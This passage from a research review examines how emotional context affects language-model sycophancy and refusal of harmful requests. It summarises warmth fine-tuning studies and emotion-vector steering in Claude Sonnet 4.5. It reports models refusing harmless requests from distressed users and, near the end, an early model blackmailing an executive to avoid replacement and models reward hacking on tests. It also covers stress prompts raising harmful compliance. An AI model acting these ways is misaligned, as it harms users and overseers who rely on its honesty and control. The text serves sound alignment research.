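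Evasion fits concern for the user at least as well as it fits approval-seeking. Approval-seeking would favor agreement, yet negative moods made agreement rarer. Considerate people also put off criticism when a friend is upset, but they return to it later, which was impossible here because each model gave only a single reply. Some of the posts also contained misinformation that an upset reader would still need to hear about. Conflict avoidance would also produce evasion, even without concern for what the user needs.

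The wording of the replies is only weak evidence of the cause. An automated classifier found the strongest expressions of sympathy in replies that took no stance, but the emotions in those replies also matched the user's least. Li and colleagues suggest that such sympathy may be generic. But a caring reply to an angry person needn't sound angry, so the mismatch is only weak evidence that the sympathy is generic. A better test would add to the prompt that the user is about to act on the opinion and will suffer if it is wrong. The criticism should then return if the model had withheld it out of concern for the user, but not if it was avoiding conflict.

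Evasion counts as sycophancy, but it is closer to a refusal than to giving in to an appeal, in that an evasive model does less for the user than it normally would.

### Emotional wording and favourable feedback

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, added emotional sentences to the requests in Sharma and colleagues' tests of biased praise. They wrote 17 prompts expressing anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement, rated each for intensity, and had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more. The model then gave feedback with and without the emotional sentence and judged which feedback was more positive.

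The table shows how often it chose the feedback given with the emotional sentence, averaged over poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. A score of 0.5 means the emotion made no difference.

| Emotion | Sentences written by people | Sentences written by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Encouragement | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Insecurity | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions increase sycophancy. Joy made the feedback more favourable on average, but encouragement did so only in the sentences the model wrote. Insecurity had the largest effect, making the feedback less favourable.

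The paper's example of an insecure sentence expresses doubt that the model can solve the problem, and its examples of encouragement tell the model that it has a good chance. These sentences are about the user's confidence in the model, so an insecure user here is a sceptical one. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models go easier on vulnerable users. A model that becomes more critical for a sceptic may be adapting to its audience just as much as one that becomes more generous for an enthusiast.

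The experiment is weak evidence. One small model wrote most of the sentences, answered them and judged the results, and the paper reports no significance tests. The score doesn't measure whether the work deserved the more favourable feedback. The paper groups the results by emotion but not by rated intensity, so they can't show whether stronger feelings have stronger effects. On factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, the emotional sentences changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points.

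### Stressful stories and harmful requests

In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied refusal instead. They placed a short text in the system prompt, then sent a model 520 harmful requests from a standard test set, one at a time. Some of the texts were immersive first-person stories adapted from clinical training material. Five were stressful, including a combat ambush, a hurricane and a home invasion. Six were relaxing, such as an autumn walk or a tropical beach. Two neutral texts of similar length were about legislatures and vacuum cleaners.

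The ten models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Medium 3.1 and five smaller open-weight models. A classifier counted a request as successful only if the reply clearly gave the harmful help. The models gave such help for 1.58% of requests after a neutral text and 2.61% after a stressful story. The paper reports this as a 65.2% relative increase, which amounts to about one more harmful answer per hundred requests. With no system prompt, the rate was 1.81%.

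After a relaxing story the rate was 1.61%, almost the same as after a neutral text. The relaxing stories were also vivid and personal, so those features alone can't explain the effect of stress. But the stressful stories contained more danger and violence, and a model might respond to an apparent emergency or violent subject matter rather than to the emotion. The 26,000 stressful trials also came from only five stories, so another frightening story could have a quite different effect.

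The team tried to measure the emotion more directly by giving the five open models questionnaires for anxiety, depression and stress. They scored these by the probability each model assigned to each answer. Across 22 versions of the texts, higher distress scores went with more harmful answers, with correlations of at least 0.70. But the correlations may only reflect the difference between the stressful stories and the other texts. Of all the stressful versions, the longer military story produced the highest anxiety and depression scores but the lowest rate of harmful answers, 2.85%.

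The most important limit on the comparison with sycophancy is that the stories weren't about the user. No one in the conversation was described as frightened or needing comfort, so a model that complied more often after reading about an ambush wasn't obviously accommodating anybody.

### Users who mention their own distress

When the distress is the user's own, refusals tend to increase. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a short first-person statement of distress before harmless and harmful requests. Qwen3 8B left 5.7% of the harmless requests unanswered without the statement and 22.9% with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 18.2% to 21.4%. In one example, when the user claimed to feel calm, Llama explained how to write a story that resembles a deception, but when the user reported distress, it refused and suggested a mental health professional.

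Some of these replies didn't explicitly refuse but offered sympathy and left the question unanswered, much like DeepSeek's comforting but evasive replies in the experiment on unpopular opinions. The team also found that distress shifted the models' activations for harmless requests towards a pattern associated with refusal. Subtracting a strengthened version of that shift reduced the share of unanswered requests to 7.3% in both models, so at least part of the effect seems to come from the models' refusal mechanisms.

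Miao and colleagues tested 128 harmful requests per model, and adding a statement of distress barely changed the responses. Llama gave harmful help with none of the requests, with or without the statement, and Qwen went from none to one. In the *FreakOut-LLM* experiment, both models gave more harmful answers after stressful stories, by 2.3 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. Both results can be true, because 128 requests are too few to detect such small increases reliably. Miao and colleagues' results do rule out a large increase for these requests.

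In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) found a similar pattern when models used tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Eight models each attempted harmful and harmless versions of 176 tasks. Some prompts began with a short, ordinary description of the user's job and hobbies, and others added that the user had a mental health condition. Such a condition is more lasting than a mood, but it may equally signal vulnerability.

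DeepSeek 3.2 refused 56.8% of the harmful tasks with the ordinary description and 61.9% with the added disclosure. The rate rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.1% to 43.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Refusals of harmless tasks rose too, from 38.1% to 46.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Many of these changes were too small to be statistically reliable, and GPT-5 mini refused slightly fewer harmful tasks with the disclosure. In a smaller test, mentions of a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

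Without the ordinary description, DeepSeek had refused only 47.7% of the harmful tasks, so adding the job and hobbies raised refusals by more than adding the mental health condition did. The experiment on mood and moral judgment had no ordinary description as a control, and this result gives some reason to suspect that part of joy's effect there came from having any personal information at all.

### Whether the same emotions move both outcomes

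Distress is the only emotion with reasonably good evidence on both honest judgment and refusal, and its effects don't look like a single tendency to yield. When the context shows that a user is distressed, models withhold more criticism. They aren't noticeably more willing to help that user with harmful requests, and they are often more reluctant to help at all. Stressful stories slightly increase harmful help, but that experiment has no distressed user to please.

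The evidence on positive moods supports the same conclusion. Responses omitted more criticism when notes described the user as joyful, while relaxing stories had no measurable effect on refusal. However, joy and relaxation are different states, and the stories did not describe the user. Loneliness had the largest effect on moral judgment, but none of these experiments tested whether it affects refusal of harmful requests.

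Models may treat a distressed user as easily hurt and become more cautious in everything they say, which would explain most of these results. Caution would lead them to leave out criticism and to turn down requests that could end badly, so sycophancy and refusal would rise together. If sycophancy and giving in to emotional appeals came from the same willingness to yield, sycophancy should instead rise as refusal falls.

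This is still a conjecture. Yildirim suggests that models may apply stricter rules when a message contains a sign of vulnerability, but notes that the words "mental health" alone could trigger a safety filter, or that the extra text could distract from the task. The explanation also doesn't account for joy. The obvious test would be to measure moral judgment and harmful compliance in the same models with the same emotional message, but none of these experiments did that.

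It also provides little evidence about what happens when a distressed user pleads. A plea adds a demand to the emotion, so the model can no longer satisfy the user by offering sympathy and changing the subject. The model might still refuse out of caution, or it might give in to the demand.

### Comparing models

The table compares the five model families that appear in both the moral judgment and stressful story experiments, to test whether families prone to one effect are also prone to the other. Each row has to pair two different models from the same family.

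| Family | Critical verdicts dropped when addressing the user | Further effect of a note about the user's mood | Change in harmful answers after a stressful story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 27.7% (Sonnet 4.5) | Small | +0.23 points (Haiku 4.5) |
| GPT | 40.6% (GPT-5) | Moderate | +0.08 points (GPT-5 mini) |
| Gemini | Between Claude and GPT-5 (2.5 Flash) | 17.1 to 25.0 points | +0.88 points (3 Flash) |
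| Llama | 46.3% (3.3 70B) | Small | +2.25 points (3.1 8B) |
| Qwen | Between Claude and GPT-5 (2.5 7B) | Moderate | +2.52 points (Qwen3 8B) |

When compared by the share of dropped verdicts, Claude and Llama fit the idea of shared proneness, since Claude is low on both measures and Llama is high on both. GPT doesn't fit, because GPT-5 dropped many verdicts while GPT-5 mini hardly reacted to stress. When compared by the effect of mood, Llama doesn't fit either. With only five model families, changing one entry can create or remove a pattern, and Claude's entry for mood would change a great deal if the user had mentioned the distress in conversation.

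The results in the column on stressful stories are less certain than they look, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few harmful answers for a precise estimate. Stress multiplied its odds of giving one by an estimated 2.21, slightly more than for Gemini 3 Flash, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 9.96. The lack of a significant effect is therefore not good evidence that Claude resists stress. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also became more compliant under persuasion in the Wharton experiments, so a model that shows no clear effect from one kind of pressure may still respond to another.

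Emotional context can affect the same model in opposite ways. Gemini 3 Flash gave more harmful answers after stressful stories, but refused harmful tasks more often when the user disclosed a mental health condition. The experiments used different messages and different tasks, and either difference could explain the reversal.

Sycophancy scores also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared developers' programming interfaces with ordinary users' chat interfaces. In moral judgments, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic 20.4% of the time through the programming interface and about 45% of the time in the chat interface. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 82.3% to 43.3%, so it was by far the most sycophantic of the four models tested through the programming interface but about level with ChatGPT in the chat interface.

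How sycophantic a model is depends partly on the type of pressure. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), each of three models was most vulnerable to a different type. For Llama it was emotional pressure, which led it to abandon what it knew in 59.9% of cases on one set of questions and 76.1% on another. Yet in the experiment on moral judgment, a Llama model was among the least affected by a note about the user's mood. Emotional pressure and emotional background may therefore need to be measured separately.

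Even so, two papers support a partly shared susceptibility to social pressure on questions of fact. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) found that models that gave way more often to emotional pressure also gave way more often when a supposed expert corrected them (a correlation of 0.74). But models that more often copied the user's mistakes deferred less to authority (−0.51). *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tendency to defer to one user explained about 31% of the variation among 15 models in how often they went along with a group. Neither paper deals with harmful requests.

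No study appears to have measured both sycophancy and the appeal effect across a large set of models. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored eight models for sycophancy and refusal, but all were from the Gemini family and the prompts didn't isolate emotional appeals. With no special instructions, the models averaged 3.27 out of 5 for sycophancy on demands for praise and 1.72 on requests for help with unethical acts. Whether the model had refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. The same Gemini judge scored both, which would tend to inflate the overlap, so the true figure may be smaller.

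The closest match is *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours. It used 904 realistic scenarios, many with several turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the replies from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation.

Resistance to sycophancy correlated with this general factor at 0.885. Resistance to attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, the nearest equivalent to refusal under pressure, correlated with it at 0.954. If the factor were the only link between the two, they would correlate with each other at about 0.84. Refusal to produce harmful content had a lower correlation with the factor, 0.663, which on the same assumption implies a correlation of about 0.59 with resistance to sycophancy. Most models scored near the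 maximum on harmful content, so there was less variation to correlate with other measures.

This is the best evidence so far for shared proneness, but the shared factor is much broader than a weakness for social pressure, since it also covers privacy protection, sabotage and cheating on tasks. Developers who invest heavily in safety training probably improve all of these together, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this could explain the pattern. General capability also accounted for about half of the variation in the factor among the 19 models with a capability score.

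The scenarios also overlap. In one sycophancy test, a user with depression begs the model to support a plan to quit a stable job and trade stocks with their savings. A model that gives in has both yielded to an emotional appeal and told the user what they wanted to hear, so the sycophancy score already includes some of the behaviour it would need to be compared with. The benchmark also can't measure the effect of the appeal, because it doesn't repeat each harmful request without the pressure.

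## Training models to be warm: more sycophancy, unchanged direct refusal

Comparing two different models can't show what makes one more sycophantic, because they differ in too many ways. Fine-tuning lets researchers change one trait and then compare the model with its earlier self. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Their warm models agreed with more false beliefs but refused harmful requests about as often as before. The harmful requests contained no emotional appeals, so the study doesn't show whether giving in to such appeals is separate from sycophancy.

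### Rewriting answers to be warmer

The team sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. The sample had equal numbers of six types of conversation: refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to add empathy, reassurance and friendly, informal language, with instructions to keep the content the same. The team fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, all from 2024.

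To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a small early language model, to estimate how much likelier a text is after an opening like "My friend said" than after one like "The stranger said":

warmth(text) = log P(text | warm speaker) − log P(text | cold speaker)

Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models after two passes. Their measure of warmth is crude. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) found that it matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, and that it did worst when one reply was short and neutral. But human raters in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer.

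The test questions came from four sets with clear right answers. The team used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and the 125 questions in Disinfo, which cover conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods. The team reworded the MedQA questions as questions about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with those of two human markers on a sample.

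### More errors and more agreement with false beliefs

The warm models made more errors on every question set: 8.6 percentage points more on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. For example, when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral model replied that many believe he did and that declassified documents support the idea. After controlling for the model and the question set, error rates rose by 7.43 points on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is closer to the largest gaps than to this average.

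These errors aren't sycophancy, because the user hadn't stated a belief. When the user also suggested a wrong answer in the sycophancy test, such as London for the capital of France, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Most of this gap also appears when the user states no belief. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a gap of 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 points with one, so warmth training added about 3.4 points to the effect of the belief itself. A tutor trained this way would confirm the closer-to-the-Sun explanation of the seasons more often, but largely because it would get the seasons wrong more often for everyone.

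### Sadness, deference and high stakes

The team also tested the questions with a short added statement about the user's mood, relationship with the model or the stakes. On questions without a false belief, sadness widened the gap between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Deference, in which the user admired the model's knowledge and guidance, narrowed it to 5.2. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

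This contrast does not clearly show that warmth training taught the models to care about the user's feelings rather than to seek approval. It appears to, because a sad user seems to need comfort, while a model seeking approval would want to keep an admiring user's good opinion, so admiration should have widened the gap. But when the user has stated no belief to confirm, a wrong answer to a trivia question neither comforts nor pleases them.

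The questions with a false belief are a better test. The table shows simple averages of the five models' results in the appendix of the 2025 version, so the numbers differ slightly from the estimates above.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, no belief stated (points) | Extra errors by warm models, false belief stated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Sadness | 11.3 | 14.7 |
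| Anger | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| Closeness | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| High stakes | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| Happiness | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Deference | 4.7 | 10.0 |

When the user states a false belief, sadness still has the largest effect, but deference no longer narrows the gap, and closeness is also associated with a wider one. Perhaps praising a model's expertise prompts it to answer more like an expert, which helps only when the right answer doesn't contradict the user. The contrast between sadness and deference is therefore weak evidence against approval-seeking.

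The results also don't fit a concern for users' real interests. In the high-stakes versions, users said that their career, reputation or signed contracts depended on the information. These users most needed a correction, yet the gap was wider for them than for users who added nothing. If warmth training taught the models any concern for users, it was concern for users' feelings in the moment.

The effect of sadness also varied greatly between models. When a user stated a false belief, warmth training raised Qwen's errors by 27.5 points if the user was sad, versus 13.2 without the sadness. Sadness also affected both Llama models, but it changed that increase by no more than about half a point for GPT-4o and Mistral. Before the training, sadness lowered accuracy by less than a point on average. The training therefore created most of the sensitivity to sadness, but only in three of the five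 models.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever it is meant to teach, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

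The most informative check was cold fine-tuning. The team had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a terse, unemotional style, then trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten versions. Errors rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so training on these conversations doesn't by itself make these three models much less accurate.

Instructing the same three models to be warm, without any training, had weaker and less consistent effects. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. On plain questions, however, the instruction raised Llama 70B's accuracy by more than 4 points.

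Shi and colleagues argue that cold fine-tuning is the wrong comparison because it also changes the tone of the replies. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters each on ShareGPT conversations with the original replies unchanged. These models often lost at least as much accuracy as those trained on warm replies. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points with either set of replies. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the mismatch between ShareGPT's long conversations and the short test questions.

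This is a good control, and it makes the role of warmth doubtful in small models. It is weaker evidence about the larger ones, which kept their accuracy after cold fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations, which could itself have done more damage. Their results don't settle whether warmth increases sycophancy, because all three models sided with the user's stated opinion at least 93% of the time before training, which left little room for an increase.

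Comfort and agreement also seem to go together in current models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings appropriately. About half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test, two of four models still had more of these failures when the accuracy instruction explicitly allowed warmth.

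### What AdvBench can show about refusal

Ibrahim and colleagues used AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to check whether warmth training had weakened the models' safeguards. GPT-4o judged whether each reply began to help with the request or showed willingness to help. The researchers concluded that warm and original models refused at similar rates and that weakened safeguards were unlikely to explain the loss of accuracy.

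Four of the five models had refused more than 95% of the requests before the training, which is so close to the maximum that even a real weakening may barely show. Warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 1.5. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often each model would have refused if the training had multiplied the odds of complying with a harmful request by the same amount. The other figures come from the 2025 version.

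| Model | Extra errors when the user states a false belief (points) | Refusal before training | Refusal after training | Refusal if the odds of complying had risen as much as the odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 13.2 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Llama 70B | 4.5 | 95.4% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.2 | 97.9% | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Mistral Small | 13.4 | 51.5% | 52.1% | 40.9% |

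For Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, the actual refusal rate after training is within about half a point of the rate in the last column. The results for these models are therefore compatible both with no weakening of refusal and with a weakening as large as the loss of accuracy.

Mistral provides much better evidence. It refused only about half of the requests before training, so its refusal rate had plenty of room to fall. Its errors rose more than almost any other model's, yet its refusal rate hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for its rate after training runs from 47.7% to 56.4%, well above the 40.9% in the last column. Still, a moderate change might not show up in the refusal rate if Mistral almost always refuses half of the requests and almost always grants the rest, because few requests would then be borderline.

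The training data may also help explain why the models kept refusing. The team included refusals in about a sixth of the conversations so that they wouldn't accidentally teach the models to stop refusing. GPT-4o rewrote these refusals to be warm too. The team didn't set aside a similar share for conversations in which the assistant kindly corrects a user's false belief. The models may have kept refusing but become more sycophantic because they were trained on more warm refusals than warm corrections. If so, the different outcomes would reflect the choice of examples and wouldn't show that the two behaviours have separate causes.

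A later experiment suggests that warmth training can weaken direct refusal. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) applied the same rewriting method to four small models and tested them on 300 harmful instructions. Two models complied more often after the training. On a second set, which included both plain and manipulative prompts, one model gave more harmful replies.

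Several features of this experiment probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases, so they would have missed a refusal in friendlier words. One of the four models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, already complied with 94% of the instructions before training. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model, was also 20 times as high as the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models.

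Cheung and Yang then changed the training conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the assistant stayed warm while calming them down. This reduced harmful replies on both sets in all four models, and the models were still warmer than the originals. So whether warmth training weakens refusal seems to depend on what else the assistant does in the training examples.

They also looked for a shared internal cause by comparing the models' directions for warmth and for compliance with harmful requests. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Before training, the average absolute cosine was below 0.08 in three models, and warmth training reduced it further. In Llama it was 0.85, but the researchers suggest this could be because the model had weak safety training and was used to define the compliance direction.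 So in most of these models, making replies warmer doesn't by itself push the activations towards compliance.

### The missing test

Even a perfect measurement of direct refusal couldn't answer the main question, because it wouldn't show whether the appeal effect had changed. The tutor in the earlier example had an appeal effect of 15 points. After warmth training, it might still reveal the quiz answer in 4 of 100 plain attempts, but in 40 of 100 attempts with the guilt appeal. Its appeal effect would then have risen to 36 points with no change in direct refusal.

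The missing test would give the original and warm versions of each model the same harmful requests, worded plainly, with a neutral sentence added, and with appeals to guilt, pity or affection. The original model would need to refuse each request only some of the time, so that its refusal rate could rise or fall. Comparing the warm version with one trained on cold replies and another trained on unaltered replies would show whether any change came from the warmth.

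If sycophancy and giving in to emotional appeals come from the same disposition, warmth training should increase the appeal effect, especially in models like Qwen that became much more willing to accept false beliefs. If they are separate, the appeal effect should stay about the same even as sycophancy rises. The test should also include harmless requests that models sometimes refuse, to detect a general readiness to comply. Wang, Zou and Wu instead reduce sycophancy and then test refusal.

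Shi and colleagues came closest to running this test. They took 100 harmful prompts and added a sentence expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the emotional sentences lowered the share of safe replies from 83% to 82% in the original model and from 91% to 90% in a warm version. For a small DeepSeek model, they raised it from 85% to 90% in the original and from 84% to 88% in the warm version. Warmth training made almost no difference to how the emotional sentences affected safety. The desperate sentences, some of which pleaded for help, didn't reduce the share of safe replies in any of the four versions. Happy sentences reduced it most, by 6 points in the original Llama and 4 in the warm one.

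These results count against a large increase in the appeal effect, but they can't show whether a model that has become more sycophantic also gives in to more appeals. Shi and colleagues had trained the warm versions on a different set of conversations, which included 400 examples about safety, and the training hadn't made them more sycophantic on the team's own test. Most of the added sentences also only described a mood, and none blamed the model for refusing or offered it affection.

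## Emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and their effect on sycophancy

Warmth training changes a whole model at once, so it can't show which internal patterns make a warm model more agreeable. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found directions in the model's activations that correspond to emotions, and steering along some of them made the model more or less sycophantic. One of these directions, the "loving" vector, becomes active when the model is about to answer someone in distress. This suggests one way a user's feelings could lead a model to give in, but the study tested only part of that process.

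### From stories to emotion vectors

The team listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character felt that emotion, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the feeling had to come through in what the character did, said and thought. The team then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, leaving out the opening, where the emotion might not be apparent yet.

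They then found each emotion's vector by subtraction, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for sycophancy:

vector(loving) = average activation over the "loving" stories − average activation across all the emotions

This difference can still include features unrelated to emotion. If the loving stories happened to contain more dialogue, for example, the vector would partly represent dialogue. The team therefore ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the main patterns of variation in its activations (enough to account for half of the total variance), and removed them from every emotion vector. The main findings also held without this step.

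### Do the vectors track meaning or wording?

In text that the team hadn't used to build the vectors, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The team wrote twelve messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a parent whose daughter had just taken her first steps, and the matching vectors were generally active on them.

These results could still depend on vocabulary alone, since a story about grief will tend to use words like "funeral" even if it never mentions grief. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this with an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The stories came from another model that had followed the same instructions. Averaging the numbers for the words in a story was enough to pick the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of new stories, compared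 with about 8% for guessing. So reading an emotion from a model's activations doesn't show that the model represents anything beyond word associations.

A test with doses of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, is better evidence because the wording barely changes. A user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose they took is either a safe 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The two versions looked much the same in the model's early layers. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, even though the user was equally cheerful in both versions. So the vectors can reflect what a situation means, not only the user's expressed mood.

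Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* compares this use of the word to "memory" in a laptop, which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering. The findings don't imply that Claude feels anything. The model learned these patterns by predicting human writing, and the same vectors become active for a fictional character, the user and Claude's own replies. The researchers also found no lasting emotional state in the activations, only vectors that track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage. These findings don't rule out feelings either, because the experiments would come out the same whether or not the model had them.

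### The "loving" vector before a reply

When a user says everything is terrible, the "loving" vector activates before Claude's sympathetic reply and remains active during it, according to *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. This activation could reflect either the user's feelings or the reply the model is about to write.

To separate the two, the team wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before the reply. The second measurement predicted the reply's emotional content better (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the first), so the vectors seem to capture something about the coming reply.

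The "loving" vector rose between the two points in all eight cases. The rise is not specific to distress, since one user was complaining about a boring sales report and another had just learned that honey never spoils.

The representation also doesn't always precede a soft judgment. When a user was sure that their weeks of chest pains were nothing, Claude began its reply by saying that it needed to be direct. When another user had put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, Claude said it was concerned. In the tutoring example, the representation could precede either a kind correction of the student's mistake about the seasons or false reassurance.

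### Steering towards and away from positive emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Claude with the emotion vectors during tests of sycophancy. Some test users made unlikely claims, such as that their paintings predicted the future or that a dead grandfather was communicating with them. Without steering, the "loving" vector was strongly active where Claude validated the user's experience and less active where it gently pushed back. These details need more caution than the main result because they come from *Designed in the Wrong Way*, an essay drafted with an AI's help that argues for close relationships between people and AI.

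Strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic. Weakening these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher, as *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, a commentary on the study, describes.

This trade-off suggests that the vectors affect Claude's manner towards the user as well as its judgment of the user's claim. A tutor steered away from "loving" might correct a student's mistake but also belittle her. It might also criticise a correct answer, which could make it look less sycophantic without improving its judgment. The researchers recommend training models to give "honest pushback delivered with warmth". In the reply about chest pains, the "loving" vector rose before a frank warning, which suggests that this is possible.

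A forum post, *The Geometry of Yes*, repeated the experiment with two open models, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. It used 100 prompts about delusions, bad business ideas, unreal beliefs, faulty code and pseudoscience. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply validated a false or questionable claim, and rated its tone as warm, neutral or harsh.

Steering strength, measured relative to the usual size of the activations, ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 for Qwen and from −0.2 to 0.2 for Gemma, which became unstable outside that range. Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Adding the average of the "happy", "loving" and "proud" vectors made both models more sycophantic and warmer. Subtracting it made Qwen harsher at high strengths, but Gemma never became harsh. The link between positive emotion and sycophancy appears in all three models, but the trade-off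 with harshness may depend on the model.

### Positive emotion or approval-seeking?

*The Geometry of Yes* also tested whether positive emotions increase sycophancy because they overlap with approval-seeking. It built a second direction from stories about characters who sought approval or validation, or tried to please people. Steering along this direction raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma.

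The approval-seeking direction was similar to the positive emotion direction, so the part they shared was removed from one direction at a time. If a model's activations had only two numbers, positive emotion might be (1, 0) and approval-seeking (3, 2), and removing the shared part from approval-seeking would leave (0, 2). Steering along what was left of approval-seeking no longer increased sycophancy, but steering along what was left of positive emotion still did.

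The post concludes that approval-seeking doesn't drive sycophancy and that the remaining approval-seeking direction lowers it. But in Qwen, steering with this direction only reduced sycophancy from roughly 20% to about 18%, which is safer to describe as no clear effect. The subtraction may also have removed too much. If a character in a story seeks approval mainly by being pleasant, removing the pleasantness also removes most of the approval-seeking. And a direction that represents the concept of approval-seeking may not be the one that would make the model itself seek approval. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that models deferred to users' false beliefs about equally whether or not the user would see the answer.

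In a second version of the test, the user replied with mild frustration, repeated the claim and accused the model of being dismissive, but gave no new evidence. Qwen was more sycophantic in this version even without steering. This is close to an emotional appeal, but the user wanted agreement, not harmful help. The repetition alone might have caused the increase, and the test can't rule this out because it had no version in which the user repeated the claim calmly.

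Anthropic's results also bear on whether training with human ratings makes models emotionally eager to please. The company compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and found that this training made emotion vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. According to *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, Sofroniew and colleagues speculated that training against sycophancy was partly responsible. At least in this model, the training as a whole seems to have shifted emotion representations away from cheerfulness.

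### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The "desperate" vector affected a different group of failures. In one test, Claude acted as a company's email assistant and learned from the emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" cut it to zero. The released model rarely attempts blackmail.

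Another experiment gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the tests instead of solving the problem, from about 5% to about 70%. Steering towards "calm" again had the opposite effect. Some replies under "desperate" steering showed no sign of emotion and read as methodical.

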